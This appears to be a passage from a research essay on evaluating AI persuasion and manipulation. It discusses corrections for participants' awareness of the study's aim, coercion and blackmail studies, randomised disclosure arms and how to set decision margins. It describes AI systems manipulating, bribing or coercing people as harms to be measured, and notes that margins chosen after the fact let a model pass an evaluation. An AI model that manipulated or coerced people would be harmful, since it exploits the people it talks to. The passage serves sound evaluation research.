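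Disclosing the AI's intent would not necessarily weaken coercion, because a blackmailer wants the target to understand the threat. Participants' awareness that they are in a study is the larger problem, because they would probably assume that a university or company would not carry out a threat against them. Dassanayake and colleagues, who count coercion and bribery as forms of manipulation, say that studies of blackmail, bribery and coercion may not be feasible with people, and suggest using another AI as the target. That avoids the ethical problem of testing on people, but Akbulut and colleagues warn that such tests are informative only to the extent that the simulated user is realistic.

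In a long relationship, the correction could be smaller or larger than in a short one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to a disclosure, which would weaken its effect. Someone who learns after three months that a trusted companion was working for a scammer might instead reject everything it ever told them. Google DeepMind's CCL refers to high-stakes contexts and to change over the course of interactions, which is closer to these cases than to a ten-minute chat about tuition fees. Google DeepMind (2026) says it is still working out how to test higher-stakes situations ethically.

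The objection is a good reason not to treat 11.6 points as a measurement, but a weaker reason to leave the result at 6. Making no correction assumes that the warning had no effect, which the evidence on political issues contradicts. A borrowed ratio is more useful as a stress test. If a model stays below the limit under every plausible ratio, the uncertainty does not change the decision. If the verdict depends on which ratio the evaluator picks, as in the worked example, the developer needs better data from the relevant setting.

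### What a manipulation report should state

Readers need to know what participants read in order to choose a correction. Developers should publish the exact wording of the recruitment notice, consent form and instructions, and report when each appeared and how prominent it was.

Researchers should also report how many participants suspected the aim, and what made them suspicious. It is best to ask this with an open question, after the final ratings but before the debriefing. Results for suspicious and unsuspicious participants are worth reporting separately, but the difference is not a clean estimate of *r*, since suspicious people may have been harder to persuade anyway.

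A randomised disclosure arm gives a much better estimate. The developer would conceal the aim from most participants, disclose it to a random group, and keep the model and topic the same. It could then estimate *r* from its own study instead of using a value from research on politics. With about 500 people in each group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could estimate the effect of their disclosure to within about 2.4 points. Adding a similar arm would nearly double the size of the Gemini 3 Pro study, a modest cost for a company that trains frontier models. This design would still not measure the effect of study awareness.

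Studies need to measure behaviour that resembles the harm in question, as well as attitudes. For financial manipulation, that might be a choice between real products with small sums at stake. For an attack on an employee, it might be whether a participant shares a dummy password the researchers told them to protect. Ideally, participants would make this choice days later, apparently outside the study. The report should give the full distribution of outcomes or the rate of harmful acts, since an average can hide the few people who complied completely.

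The developer should state its limit and its margin as numbers, so that an outsider can check whether the margin covers a halving of the effect. In the worked example, an evaluator who wanted to allow for the upper end of Orchinik and Rand's interval would accept a result from warned participants only if it were below 10 × (1 − 0.595), or about 4 points. The upper end of the study's own confidence interval, not just its average, should fall below this cutoff. The developer should choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made small enough for the model to pass.
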